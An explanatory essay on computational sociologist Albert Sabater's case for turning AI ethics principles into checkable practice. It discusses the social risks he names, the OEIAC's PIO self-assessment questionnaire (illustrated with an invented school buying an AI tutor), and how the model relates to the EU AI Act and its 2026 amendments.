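# Albert Sabater on turning AI ethics principles into practice

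## What does Albert Sabater argue, and which social risks lie behind the argument?

Albert Sabater Coll is a computational sociologist at the University of Girona, in Catalonia, who writes and lectures on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He has a doctorate in social statistics from the University of Manchester, with a thesis on biases in population data, according to *Albert Sabater Coll* (2023), a profile by CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture. He also directs the Observatory of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence of Catalonia (OEIAC, from its Catalan initials). His main argument is that published principles of AI ethics achieve little until the organisations that make or use AI can check their own systems against them.

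The observatory is a university chair with a public mission. The Catalan government, the Generalitat de Catalunya, approved an AI strategy called CATALONIA.AI on 18 February 2020, and OEIAC says it was created on 29 June that year under the strategy's "Ethics and Society" heading. Its start-up funding was modest. In a September 2020 agreement, the Universitat de Girona (2020) promised €2,000 for that year and €4,000 for each year after, and i2CAT, a non-profit foundation for internet research, contributed €45,000. The agreement gave the chair nine tasks, including choosing metrics to track AI's development in Catalonia, studying its ethical and legal consequences, identifying laws that would need changing, and drawing up good practices to help companies and public administrations adopt AI. The observatory therefore had to both monitor the technology and help it spread. According to OEIAC's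 *Functioning*, two Catalan government officials sit on its three-member monitoring commission, and it also has a much larger advisory board of academics, company staff and civil-society groups. Judging by its activity report, *Memòria d’activitats 2025*, most of its work that year consisted of seminars, training and advice. The Catalan parliament wants it to have a stronger role, and has urged the government not to allow any algorithm into the prison system until the observatory has examined and approved it.

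### What the lists of principles leave open

AI ethics principles are short published statements of values, such as transparency or fairness, that AI systems and their makers should respect. Companies, governments and professional bodies wrote many of them in the late 2010s. Soon after the government approved its strategy, the Catalan journal Revista IDEES singled out the Asilomar principles, the work on autonomous systems by the engineers' association IEEE, and the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies.

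In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), the best-known count of such guidelines, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 documents, nearly all from 2016 or later. Five principles appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84. Lists of principles have since gained official backing. According to OEIAC's infographic *UNESCO*, 193 states signed up to the UN agency's recommendation on AI ethics. OEIAC's own list has seven principles: transparency, justice, security, responsibility, privacy, autonomy and sustainability. The first five roughly match Jobin's five, in the same order.

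There were already enough AI ethics principles when the observatory opened. Sabater's argument is about what happens after an organisation adopts some. He never sets it out premise by premise, but its parts appear in his talks and in the observatory's unsigned material, and they fit together in a fairly natural order.

Sabater's argument starts from the harm that AI systems can do. On a poster for the general public, OEIAC presents ethical AI as a response to damage from misuse, abuse, bad design or unintended effects. Sabater made the point more dramatically on a panel at a Barcelona film festival. The transcript, *Mesa redonda sobre ética y autoría en la creación mediática y cinematográfica* (2023), prints his name as "Sabaté". He said that people habitually grant agency to technologies, that this usually ends badly, and that they fail to learn from it. His examples were asbestos and the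 atomic bomb. He then borrowed a line from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, that nothing is inevitable if we can understand what is going on, and he returned to it two years later. His argument depends on this idea, because checking a system is only useful if somebody can still change it.

AI ethics principles describe what is worth protecting. In *Desarrollando un plan de acción para la adopción de la IA*, a set of slides for teachers, Sabater Coll (2024) calls applying them an obligation, not an option. Under the heading "educational Collingridge", Sabater also applies David Collingridge's dilemma to schools. The dilemma is that a technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to steer by the time they are known. Sabater argues that schools now know something about the effects of AI but still base their decisions more on hype than on evidence, which makes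 the technology look unavoidable in whatever form it arrives.

The next step in his argument is the most important, but he states it least directly. He comes closest in a lecture to a university research forum in Andorra in November 2025, which he published as *Ètica i transparència en l’ús de la IA a les universitats* (2026). People can use an AI tool, he says, without knowing anything about ethics. He adds that they have to learn what responsibility means when they work with such tools, and what it entails for security, privacy or autonomy. A school may, for example, have put "privacy" in its mission statement, but a teacher who wants to paste a pupil's essay into a chatbot still needs to know where the text goes, whether the pupil's name is in it, and who in the school has the authority to decide.

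Sabater therefore concludes that organisations need training, as well as metrics and indicators to judge how far they meet expectations. The observatory built its PIO model, a self-assessment questionnaire, to provide these metrics and indicators.

Sabater's claim that principles do not fully determine conduct has solid support from outside Catalonia. Jobin and her co-authors found that documents that name the same principle differ on what it means, whom it binds and how to carry it out. Sabater's conclusion is less secure. If principles leave an organisation without instructions, somebody has to work the instructions out and check them, but the argument so far does not show that this should be the organisation itself rather than a regulator or an outside auditor.

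The observatory was already developing this line of thought in its 2021 report, "Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society". According to DS4DS's *Artificial intelligence, ethics and society* (2021), a post by a university research group in data science, the observatory's researchers combined a review of the international literature with the opinions of experts from the Catalan AI sector. The post singles out one of these experts, Elisabet Golobardes, who also sits on the observatory's advisory board. There is no sign that the observatory also consulted people subject to automated decisions.

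The table of contents, which a blogger reproduced in *AI everywhere (6)* (2021), starts with the main principles, followed by the risks, the responses of institutions and businesses, a chapter titled "How to move towards ethical AI?" and then the European Union's proposal for regulation. The part on expert opinion opens with the question of whether ethics should be a restriction on AI, a secondary objective or the main one. It then covers AI as a factor in human "debilitation" and, separately, in human empowerment, so loss of ability was on the observatory's agenda more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

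### AI as a washing machine

In his Andorra lecture, Sabater says he wants AI to become a "normal" technology, as normal as a washing machine, an oven or a car. He says many steps remain before that happens, and one of them is for society to become competent with the technology and not just equipped with it.

He calls the way there responsible AI and gives it three ingredients. First, people who use AI should know at least the basics of the ethics and the law, because they are more than customers. He compares this to reading the instructions for the washing machine or being able to change a wheel. Second, institutions, not students, should constantly monitor both what happens in-house and their dealings with suppliers. They should be ready to tell a supplier that they will not buy the software unless the supplier changes it. Third, users should keep up a critical, "Socratic" questioning,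 asking what the AI is for and what it brings us, and should write down what they chose and why. He suggests that students document their use of a chatbot much as they already cite their reading, by recording the instructions they gave, where it worked and where it failed.

Sabater is also quite positive about the benefits. A new tool makes people curious. A language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which produces text from patterns in a huge body of writing) can give any number of examples of a difficult concept. Even its mistakes are useful, because a teacher can ask students to find the errors in an answer.

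The household comparison suits the first ingredient but is slightly awkward for the rest. A washing machine does the same thing every time. Sabater himself tells his audience that language models, unlike calculators, work with probabilities, so the same question put to several devices in a classroom gets different answers. It is useful for drivers to know how to change a wheel, but cars also became normal with the help of driving tests, type approval and periodic inspections, which countries leave to outsiders rather than to drivers themselves.

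### The social risks

Most of the risks Sabater names affect people who use AI a lot, and he returns most often to the habit of treating machines as persons. In *¿Es ético que una IA adopte roles humanos?*, a 2025 classroom guide for the "la Caixa" Foundation, he distinguishes three forms of this mistake. If users credit a chatbot with emotions, they come to trust it and rely on it too much. If they credit it with intelligence, they may drop human supervision of the decisions that need it. If they credit it with moral reasoning, it becomes hard to establish who is responsible for a decision.

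His evidence that people do this easily is old but good. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was surprised that very short exposure to it could induce delusional thinking in quite normal people. Sabater puts some of the blame on developers, who he writes have a reason to make their systems sound friendly and empathetic, since a user who feels listened to stays longer. He wants designers to make systems disclose what they are and what they cannot do. On the film-festival panel, he tried to counter the tendency with different vocabulary, asking whether as many people would have come if the organisers had called the subject "interpolative statistics".

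The next risk is over-dependence. Sabater says in the Andorra lecture that professionals who do not exercise their abilities lose them, and he includes teachers and administrative staff along with students. He reports that doctors say professionals lose the skill if the machine does everything. He wants graduates who are good with or without the technology, and he pictures them in a job interview where they have to manage without it. His evidence is thin. He refers to warnings from researchers and from the companies themselves about "cognitive offloading", which means handing over mental work to a device, but he names no study and doesn't say how large the effect is.

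Weaker critical thinking is a closely related risk with a different mechanism. Sabater thinks a chatbot helps only people who already know the subject reasonably well, because others can't tell a good answer from a bad one. His example of misuse is asking a chatbot whether to take a medicine. He thinks people should consult a professional first and a chatbot only afterward, if at all. His rule for students is to do the work first and then, if they like, compare it with the chatbot's answer.

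Sabater says more about disinformation in the guide than in the lecture. One source of it is careless use, and another is a loop in which AI systems learn from AI-generated text, so that quality declines. He adds that the people who label training data by hand contribute to this loop. He puts their number in the millions and says that between 33% and 46% of them use generative AI for the job. That range comes from 2023 reporting, and it is probably safer to treat it as evidence that the practice exists than as a measure of how common it is today.

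Most of what Sabater says about bias is in the same guide. He says training data come from sources that are not varied enough, and suggests using minority languages more as one remedy. He adds that developers don't disclose what is in the data. Without that information, he argues, nobody can guarantee that a system excludes sensitive attributes such as income or postcode, so its fairness stays in doubt. In the lecture, he is blunter about privacy. He says students should learn not to share personal information with chatbots, because many models run online and malicious actors exist. Banks and public bodies already forbid their staff to share it.

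Another risk Sabater raises is uniform language. He says, roughly, that we do not want to end up talking like ChatGPT. He supports this with a chart from Harvard researchers who used the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to place ChatGPT among the nations as if it were a country. But the chart only describes the chatbot, and he presents no evidence on whether the people who use it begin to sound alike.

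Sabater argues that AI's environmental impact is a reason not to use it for simple problems, just as people who own a car still walk. He gives no figure for that impact. In 2023 he went further and told the film-festival audience that art with an unsustainable carbon footprint would stop being art, or at least that most of the public would think so.

Sabater discussed work mainly in that same panel. He said artists should worry about losing their jobs, as everyone else has to, but he blamed an economic system that is very good at deciding who should go, not the technology. He cited Japan and South Korea as evidence that mass automation does not simply replace people. He recommended the book *Robots Won't Save Japan* for its conclusion that somebody ends up having to look after the robots.

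Sabater does not include human extinction in his list of risks. Patrícia Ventura, a communication scholar who chaired the panel, made the remarks about it there. She called talk of machines that become conscious and wipe out humanity a story without evidence, and said it hides present problems such as biased hiring software. Sabater took up her point about vocabulary but did not discuss extinction.

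### Two claims about what AI can do

In the lecture, Sabater also makes two claims about AI capability that call for caution from a reader in late 2026. One is that language models are still far from high accuracy, with errors that "in some cases" reach 30–40%. He gives no source, task or model for this figure, and an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task.

An example from the classroom guide shows that how hard a question is for a chatbot depends on whether it can search the web and what reliable information it can find there. A user asks which film is likely to win the Oscar in 2024, and the chatbot has to decline because its knowledge stops in January 2022. The question becomes easy if the chatbot can search the web, but search doesn't make a question easy when the web has little reliable information on it. Sabater's range may fit some tasks and some models, but he does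 not say which, and it cannot be applied to language models in general.

The other statement, that AI remains "narrow" in the sense that it solves particular tasks, has not held up. A chess program is narrow because it only plays chess, but a single language model translates, writes computer code, explains a contract and works through a mathematics problem without being rebuilt for each task. Sabater partly concedes this in the Andorra lecture, where he calls these tools general-purpose technologies, though aimed at specific tasks. His claim in the classroom guide that language models cannot react to unfamiliar situations has the same problem.

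A weaker claim could replace Sabater's, namely that a system can attempt almost anything and still be hard to rely on where nobody can easily check the answer. Programmers can run a piece of code to see whether it works, but much of what a teacher or a social worker does has no such test.

Correcting the two claims changes the list of risks very little. The risks to privacy, of uniform language and of environmental harm do not depend on how often a model errs. Sabater's argument about responsibility does not depend on it either. Sabater wants people to keep making decisions because a machine cannot be held responsible for them, which would be true even if the machine were always right. Greater accuracy should make accidental disinformation rarer, but a more capable tool also makes it easier to produce disinformation deliberately.

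Over-dependence and loss of skill look worse than they did in the lecture. People stay alert when a tool is wrong a third of the time, but not when it is wrong one time in fifty. The remaining errors are also harder to spot, which spoils the classroom exercise of hunting for them. The risk of treating machines as persons has grown too, because better conversation makes it more tempting. On work, Sabater drew reassurance from Japan and South Korea, but that evidence concerned robots and automation as they stood in 2023 and carries less weight for systems that write text and code.

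The larger problem is that nearly every risk on the list involves a person asking a chatbot something and believing the answer. An AI system that carries out a long task by itself can do harm even when nobody reads its output, and neither good study habits nor a Socratic user will catch that harm.

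## How does the PIO model turn a principle into something that can be checked?

OEIAC's PIO model breaks down values that can't be observed directly, such as respect for privacy, into facts that can be checked. Its three levels are principles, indicators and observables. A principle is the value itself. An indicator shows how far an organisation meets the principle. An observable is a concrete, checkable fact about the system or the organisation, and it determines the indicator's value.

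When a teacher wants to paste a pupil's essay into a chatbot, the principle of privacy establishes little more than that the pupil's information deserves protection. The Universitat de Girona's *Punts a tenir en compte en les clàusules contractuals d'un sistema IA*, a list of contract points from the education version of the model, states under data governance that a school should be able to find out who has looked at the data, when and for what purpose. This can serve as an indicator, the level below the principle, because a school that cannot trace access to pupils' data is hardly protecting it. The observable comes from the university's sheet of questions for teachers, which asks whether there is a log of who consults the data. Somebody at the school can check this by asking the supplier to show the log.

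OEIAC uses the words more loosely. Its *Model PIO*, a set of slides from November 2025, shows the three terms alongside the seven principles, the questions and the results. On that reading, the questions are the indicators and the final scores are the observables. But a score exists only once somebody has filled in the questionnaire, whereas the access log is either there or missing regardless. The stricter sense is therefore more useful for anyone who wants to check an answer.

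### The seven principles

On the same slides, OEIAC gives each principle a short gloss:

- Transparency and explainability: people can explain and interpret the system, and communicate about it correctly.
- Justice and fairness: the system treats people impartially, and somebody prevents, monitors and reduces bias.
- Safety and non-maleficence: the organisation avoids foreseeable and unintended harm and has safety mechanisms.
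- Responsibility and accountability: people act with integrity, and it is clear who answers for what.
- Privacy: data protection, together with freedom and trust.
- Autonomy: users keep control, choose freely and give consent.
- Sustainability: environmental and social impact, and governance.

The seven principles overlap. The Universitat de Girona's *Transparència i explicabilitat*, a pack of classroom cards on all seven, includes a question about anomalies that threaten safety under justice and fairness. The digital divide comes up under justice, safety and sustainability. This overlap does no harm when the cards are prompts for a staff meeting, but it matters more once the answers become a score for each principle. A school could then score badly on fairness because its software lacks an error warning.

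### The German model it resembles

The PIO model's design is close to that of the 2020 VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators and observables). The VCIO model comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group, a team of researchers under the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. The group's *From Principles to Practice* starts from a complaint much like Sabater's, that the guidelines largely agree on values but don't give organisations a way to implement them.

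The German model has one more level than the Catalan one. Its criteria come between the value and the indicator, and define when a value counts as fulfilled or violated. The group uses a lake to explain why criteria are needed. Everybody wants good water quality, but people who drink from the lake and people who fish in it have different criteria for it. Both can measure phosphate, but a low level is better for the drinkers than for the fish. The group concludes that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, and that each step down involves a choice somebody has to argue for.

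The PIO model has no separate level for these choices. OEIAC made them when it wrote the questions. Users see only the finished questions and, beside each one, a legal reference that gives part of the reasoning.

The other large difference is in the answers each model allows. When asking whether anyone has documented the origin of the data, the German group offers four grades: full logging with version control, logging through an intermediary such as the data supplier, a summary of how the data are used, and nothing. The PIO model allows only yes, no or not applicable, so a school whose supplier keeps only a summary has to count that as either a yes or a no. In return, OEIAC gets a simpler model. OEIAC's *Memòria d'activitats 2024* reduces the whole model to one question that any organisation can understand, "Ho hem fet?" ("Have we done it?").

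The PIO and VCIO models are alike in more than the names of their levels. The German group proposed a label in the style of the energy-efficiency label, with ratings for six values, and OEIAC issues a badge that covers its seven principles. Both have a risk matrix. The German one plots how severe the harm could be against how much the affected person depends on the decision. The Catalan contract points include using the simplest and most intelligible model, and the German transparency table has an indicator with almost the same wording. OEIAC does not cite the VCIO model in its slides or school materials, and we can't tell from the similarities alone whether it borrowed anything.

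The German line of work has continued separately. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) extended it into a "VPCIO" model in *Implementing AI ethics* and applied the model to case studies, including one of an AI system for swapping faces.

### From an ethics checklist to a legal one

The first version of the PIO model was a checklist on the ethical use of data and AI. According to OEIAC's *The PIO Model (Principles, Indicators and Observables)*, the observatory designed it with support from the Catalan government, the University of Girona and the i2CAT foundation. OEIAC lists the report on it under 2022. Punt TIC, a Catalan government network for digital inclusion, described its aims as raising awareness and helping organisations tell appropriate actions from inappropriate ones. OEIAC was still presenting this version in February 2024, when Roca (2024), in *L'EIAC presenta el Model d'autoavaluació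 PIO*, announced it on an open-government website with the motto "How are we doing? Let's assess ourselves."

At the end of June 2024, OEIAC replaced that checklist, by then known as the beta, with the version on "Obligations and Rights". The new version kept the seven principles but reworked the content around EU law, above all the AI Act. The report justifying it, by Alexandra Lillo, Arlet Brufau and Sabater, came later. The Universitat de Girona lists it under 2025, with other reports Sabater co-wrote on a health version and an education version.

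The health version followed on 23 May 2025 and the education version on 11 June. OEIAC's *Memòria d'activitats 2023* describes an earlier plan for a health version with only two of the seven principles, transparency and responsibility, which experts had picked out as especially relevant in medicine. The later design adds EU rules on medical devices and Spanish law on patients' rights. It also takes up what OEIAC calls the "performance gap", the difference between how a system performs in the laboratory and in a real clinic. OEIAC presents the health version as a way to identify that gap. A questionnaire can reveal that nobody has tested a system in a clinic, but somebody still has to run the test to find out how large the gap is.

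### The tool from start to finish

OEIAC's slides list seven steps for using the current tool. In the first two, the user answers preliminary questions that sort the system into one of the AI Act's risk categories. The user sees the category in the third step and then starts the main assessment, which OEIAC adapts to that category.

The main assessment has more than 130 questions. Each screen has a colour band, the numbered question, a legal reference, an example and a place for the answer. Two catalogues give more background. One links each law or ethical recommendation to the relevant article and to the question that relies on it. The other collects real or hypothetical cases, with links to press or academic articles. The examples probably help a first-time user more than the legal references do, since a question about "feedback loops" means little to a head teacher who hasn't had one described.

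The organisation also signs a declaration that it is responsible for the truth of its answers. The tool then calculates the metrics. The last step shows the overall degree of fit with each of the seven principles, a risk matrix and a list of points for improvement. The organisation can also download the badge.

OEIAC has published only part of the scoring rule. It says a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, with "not applicable" as a third option, and the answers produce a metric for each principle. A colour gradient on the badge represents these metrics. The description gives no weights, so it is unclear whether a legal duty counts for more than good practice. It also doesn't give thresholds for the colours or explain how "not applicable" affects the total.

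The same 2023 plan included a fuller service, in which OEIAC's staff and outside lawyers would read an organisation's answers and send recommendations. A year later, OEIAC described the finished tool as having the badge as its last step.

### A school considers an AI tutor

Suppose a secondary school is thinking of buying an AI tutor for mathematics. The software answers pupils' questions in a chat window, judges their work and picks their next exercise. The school and its answers and scores below are invented. The questions it answers are translated and shortened from the Universitat de Girona's teacher sheet and classroom cards.

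The school first chooses who will answer. OEIAC advises organisations to pick people who are responsible for the system and have as much information as possible, so the school picks a mathematics teacher, the head of studies and the person in charge of data protection. They start with OEIAC's *Model PIO Educació versió de butxaca*, a pocket edition with ten opening questions. One is whether the school has a mechanism of responsibility if the system harms a pupil, which they can check by looking for the document. Another is whether they know the "subtle consequences" of AI systems for users. Nobody could disprove a yes to that question, and most people would give one after a short talk on the subject.

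Even the preliminary sorting is difficult for this tutor. It may be a high-risk system because it assesses pupils to steer their learning. A chatbot that only answers questions would probably belong in the limited-risk group, where OEIAC puts chatbots in general. The school would do well to get legal advice before going on.

With more than 130 questions ahead of them, one for each principle is enough to show how it goes.

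| Principle | Real question, shortened | Invented answer | What the answer rests on (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Does the school have a protocol with criteria for judging transparency? | No | Nobody has written one |
| Justice | Do the planned activities allow for the diversity of pupils? | Yes | Lesson plans for three groups |
| Safety | Has the school evaluated pupils' use of generative AI, including at home? | No | Teachers have only impressions |
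| Responsibility | Has the school put a member of staff in charge? | Yes | A name in the staff minutes |
| Privacy | Is there a log of who consults the data? | No | The supplier has not replied |
| Autonomy | Has the school made sure pupils know they are dealing with AI? | Yes | A notice on the login page |
| Sustainability | Does the school take measures to make the system more energy-efficient? | Not applicable | The supplier runs the servers |

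The school has three yeses, three noes and one "not applicable". If each question counts the same and the "not applicable" is left out, the school scores 3 out of 6, or 50%. If it counts as a no, the score is 3 out of 7, about 43%, and if it counts as a yes, the score is 4 out of 7, about 57%. These are invented scores from seven questions, and the real tool gives a metric for each principle. Still, the shade of a badge with a colour gradient could depend on a scoring rule that the school has never seen.

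Another problem with any average is that a good score on one indicator can make up for a poor score on another. The German group rules this out by treating indicators as necessary conditions. In a simple average, the teacher's name in the minutes offsets the missing access log, although naming a teacher does not help a pupil whose data a stranger has read.

The three "no" answers are more useful to the school than the percentage. The school learns that it needs a protocol, that it doesn't know what pupils do with chatbots at home, and that it should not sign with this supplier until somebody has answered the email about the log. It can also write the log into the contract. None of this requires much knowledge of AI. The best argument for the questionnaire is probably that a busy school could easily have bought the tutor without thinking of any of it.

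The school does not find out whether the tutor teaches mathematics well. The pocket edition asks a related question, whether the school can explain the system's level of accuracy, but a school can answer yes even if that level is low. The school also does not learn whether pupils would do better with the tutor than with an extra hour of a teacher's time, which is presumably what it wanted to know.

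Fairness has the same gap. One of the classroom cards describes a mathematics class where AI proposes exercises for each pupil. It raises good doubts about whether the system would notice a pupil's learning difficulty, and whether it works from patterns in which pupils with unusual histories hardly appear. The invented school answered yes on justice because it had lesson plans for three groups, but the AI could still fail exactly these pupils. To find out, a teacher would have to watch some of them work with it.

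The questions also need careful wording, because an unclear question makes a yes or no unclear. In the pocket edition, the question on autonomy is literally whether the school has taken measures to guarantee that pupils interact with an AI system. The teacher sheet has the version that makes sense, which is that pupils should be aware that they are interacting with one. Some of the prompts for learners don't fit the yes-or-no format. In OEIAC's *Preguntes a fer-nos quan utilitzem un sistema IA pel nostre aprenentatge*, pupils consider how they protect their privacy, which takes a sentence to answer, and whether the system encourages a sympathy that makes them overestimate it, where yes is the bad answer.

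One card on autonomy includes the claim that generative AI "always" confirms what the user says. That is too strong, because chatbots do contradict people, but a tutor that accepts wrong answers would be a serious problem in a mathematics class. The school could check for this in an afternoon by having a teacher enter twenty wrong solutions and count how many the tutor accepts. A colleague could repeat the test after the next software update. The count would be an observable in the strict sense. The closest item in the school materials is a contract point on testing results for different groups of pupils, and it has no pass mark.

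## How do voluntary ethics and binding law fit together in this view?

Sabater and OEIAC treat ethics and law as parts of the same job, and their questionnaire has covered both since June 2024. A school that scores badly on the PIO model suffers no penalty, but an organisation that breaks the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, can face a public authority with legal powers. How well the combined approach works depends on what the Act requires, of whom, and from what date.

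### What the Act requires

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The many systems that pose little or no risk fall into the lowest level.

Most of the detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must manage its risks, check its training data, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements. Under Article 43, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including educational ones, do this check themselves.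 Binding law therefore relies on self-assessment too, but here the provider signs a declaration with legal force, and an authority can later demand the supporting documents.

The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer" in the Act) has lighter duties. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must then notify the authority of the results. A state school with an AI tutor that assesses pupils would probably have to carry out this assessment.

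Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content. Article 95 covers voluntary codes of conduct, through which organisations can apply the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk, or make commitments on matters such as environmental sustainability. In its 2024 activity report, OEIAC similarly mentions principles like those of its own PIO model as something providers of minimal-risk systems can choose to adopt.

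### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

In 2026, EU lawmakers amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They signed it on 8 July and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the resulting dates:

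| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the marking duty for certain older content generators |
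| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, as in education or hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the supplier of the school's AI tutor must already make sure pupils know the tutor is a machine. The high-risk duties, including the impact assessment, are still a year away because the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, the official reasons for the delay were that technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching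 requirements. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quotes Hanane Taidi, head of an association of testing and certification companies, as saying that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities.

The Omnibus also softened the duty on AI literacy. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, because lawmakers thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on small firms. Sabater's first ingredient of responsible AI is basic knowledge of ethics and law, so the change relaxes the law in an area where he expects a lot.

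Spain's main AI supervisor is AESIA, a state agency in A Coruña. The government's draft law of March 2025 gives AESIA the general role but leaves some fields to existing bodies. For example, the data protection agency would supervise biometric systems, and the Central Electoral Board would cover elections. AESIA would therefore supervise an AI tutor. The Act lets each country decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a state school may be less exposed to fines than a private one. OEIAC can advise the school but cannot enforce the Act.

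### Why an organisation needs both

When OEIAC introduced its 2024 seminars, it said that ethical considerations often shape laws and that legal rules in turn influence what people consider ethical. When the two conflict, OEIAC wants organisations to look at what the people concerned need and to assess social impact beyond what the law requires. In his Andorra lecture, Sabater Coll compares the AI Act to the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which also required people to learn what they could and could not do. He adds that even if an institution does nothing, the rules create an expectation that it will change.

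OEIAC says the Act gives too little protection to privacy, equality and non-discrimination, and only begins to address environmental damage. It also objects that deployers don't have to involve civil society or affected people in the impact assessment, and that they have to specify only what they will do once a risk has materialised.

This is partly right, since Article 27 does not require a school to consult pupils or parents. The PIO model has the same gap, because the people responsible for a system answer the questions about it. The point about risks is only half right, because the deployer must also identify the likely harms and describe the human oversight in advance. OEIAC's objection that public-interest organisations cannot complain to the authorities is wrong for the final text, because Article 85 lets any natural or legal person do so, including associations.

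These are all cases where the law falls short of ethics. OEIAC gives no example of a conflict between the two, but the Omnibus provides a good one, involving fairness and privacy. To find out whether a system treats disabled pupils worse, someone has to know which pupils are disabled, and data protection law tightly restricts the use of that information. The original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, so a school that wanted to run the check itself had a good ethical reason to do something the law made very difficult. The European Union has now extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, where the check is strictly necessary.

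Binding law shares the weakness that Sabater sees in lists of principles. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives a provider as little guidance as the principle of "fairness" gives a school. The missing standards were supposed to fill in much of the detail. Until they exist, providers have to work out for themselves what counts as enough to meet a legal duty, just as organisations do when they apply an ethical principle.

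### Does the Act put a person behind every decision?

Sabater told his Andorra audience that the AI Act requires a person behind any automated decision, because a person takes on the legal responsibility. This overstates what the Act requires.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding a result or stopping the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with limited exceptions. For other high-risk systems, neither article requires a person to make or approve each decision. Neither applies to stand-alone systems before December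 2027. The Act's duties fall mostly on organisations as providers or deployers, and an individual employee does not become legally responsible just by overseeing a system.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, comes closer to what Sabater describes. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. But it makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene. A company can therefore lawfully make some decisions with no human involved until someone objects.

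The Court of Justice of the EU strengthened this right in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off whatever the score suggests. The legal scholar Pompeu Casanovas (2025), in *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, cites the case as evidence that, under European law, AI should assist human decisions, not replace them. That is a fair reading of the law's general direction, but he describes the ruling as a ban on credit decisions based on the predictions of generative systems, and it was neither a ban nor about generative AI.

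A teacher doesn't have to approve each exercise the AI tutor picks. But if the tutor decided by itself who could enter the advanced class, the school would need to look closely at Article 22.

Sabater's ethical reason for the rule is that a machine cannot answer for what it does, and this reason does not depend on the AI Act. His rule is a good example of an ethical standard that goes further than the law, and his case would be stronger if he presented it that way.

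### From legal duties to questions

The "Obligations and Rights" questionnaire turns legal duties into checks on whether an organisation has met them, with a legal reference beside each question. The accompanying resources describe the main features of conformity assessments, fundamental rights impact assessments and the transparency duties.

A question on a voluntary ethics sheet is easier to satisfy than an article of law, partly because it requires less. For example, one question on the university's sheet for teachers is whether the school has put a member of staff in charge. Article 26 of the Act imposes a similar duty for high-risk systems, but it also requires that person to have the competence, training and authority to do the job. A school that names a teacher in its minutes can truthfully answer yes and still fall short of the Act if the teacher has had no training or cannot switch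 the tutor off.

OEIAC acknowledges that using the PIO model helps with compliance with the AI Act and other applicable law but is not enough to guarantee it. This caveat appears in its 2025 activity report, in a passage on the health and education versions of the model. It is sensible, but it would be more useful next to the badge, which OEIAC describes as showing how well an entity fits legal requirements and ethical standards.

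A legal checklist also goes out of date. The Omnibus added a ban and changed the literacy duty, so a checklist written before July 2026 needs revising on both points. OEIAC says it wants to review its models periodically.

### What a contract can add

Buyers can write a principle into a purchase contract, which is a middle option between leaving it voluntary and making it law. OEIAC recommends clauses for each of its seven principles. These would require a supplier to document the system's design and decision processes, test it for bias, provide evidence of risk assessments, say who is responsible for what, comply with data protection law, build in human control and assess the environmental impact. The European Commission has also published model clauses for public buyers of AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

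Sabater suggests that institutions match the weak points they find in the self-assessment with clauses they can adapt. He wants buyers to refuse software until the supplier changes it, because otherwise any fault is the user's problem as well as the supplier's.

A contract can make a promise binding even if no law requires it. If a supplier agrees to give the school an access log within five working days and then doesn't, the school may be able to withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages, depending on what they agreed. It doesn't have to wait for AESIA or for December 2027. The delay to the high-risk rules makes such promises more useful, because for now a contract may be the only way for a buyer to get documentation that the law will later require the provider to supply.

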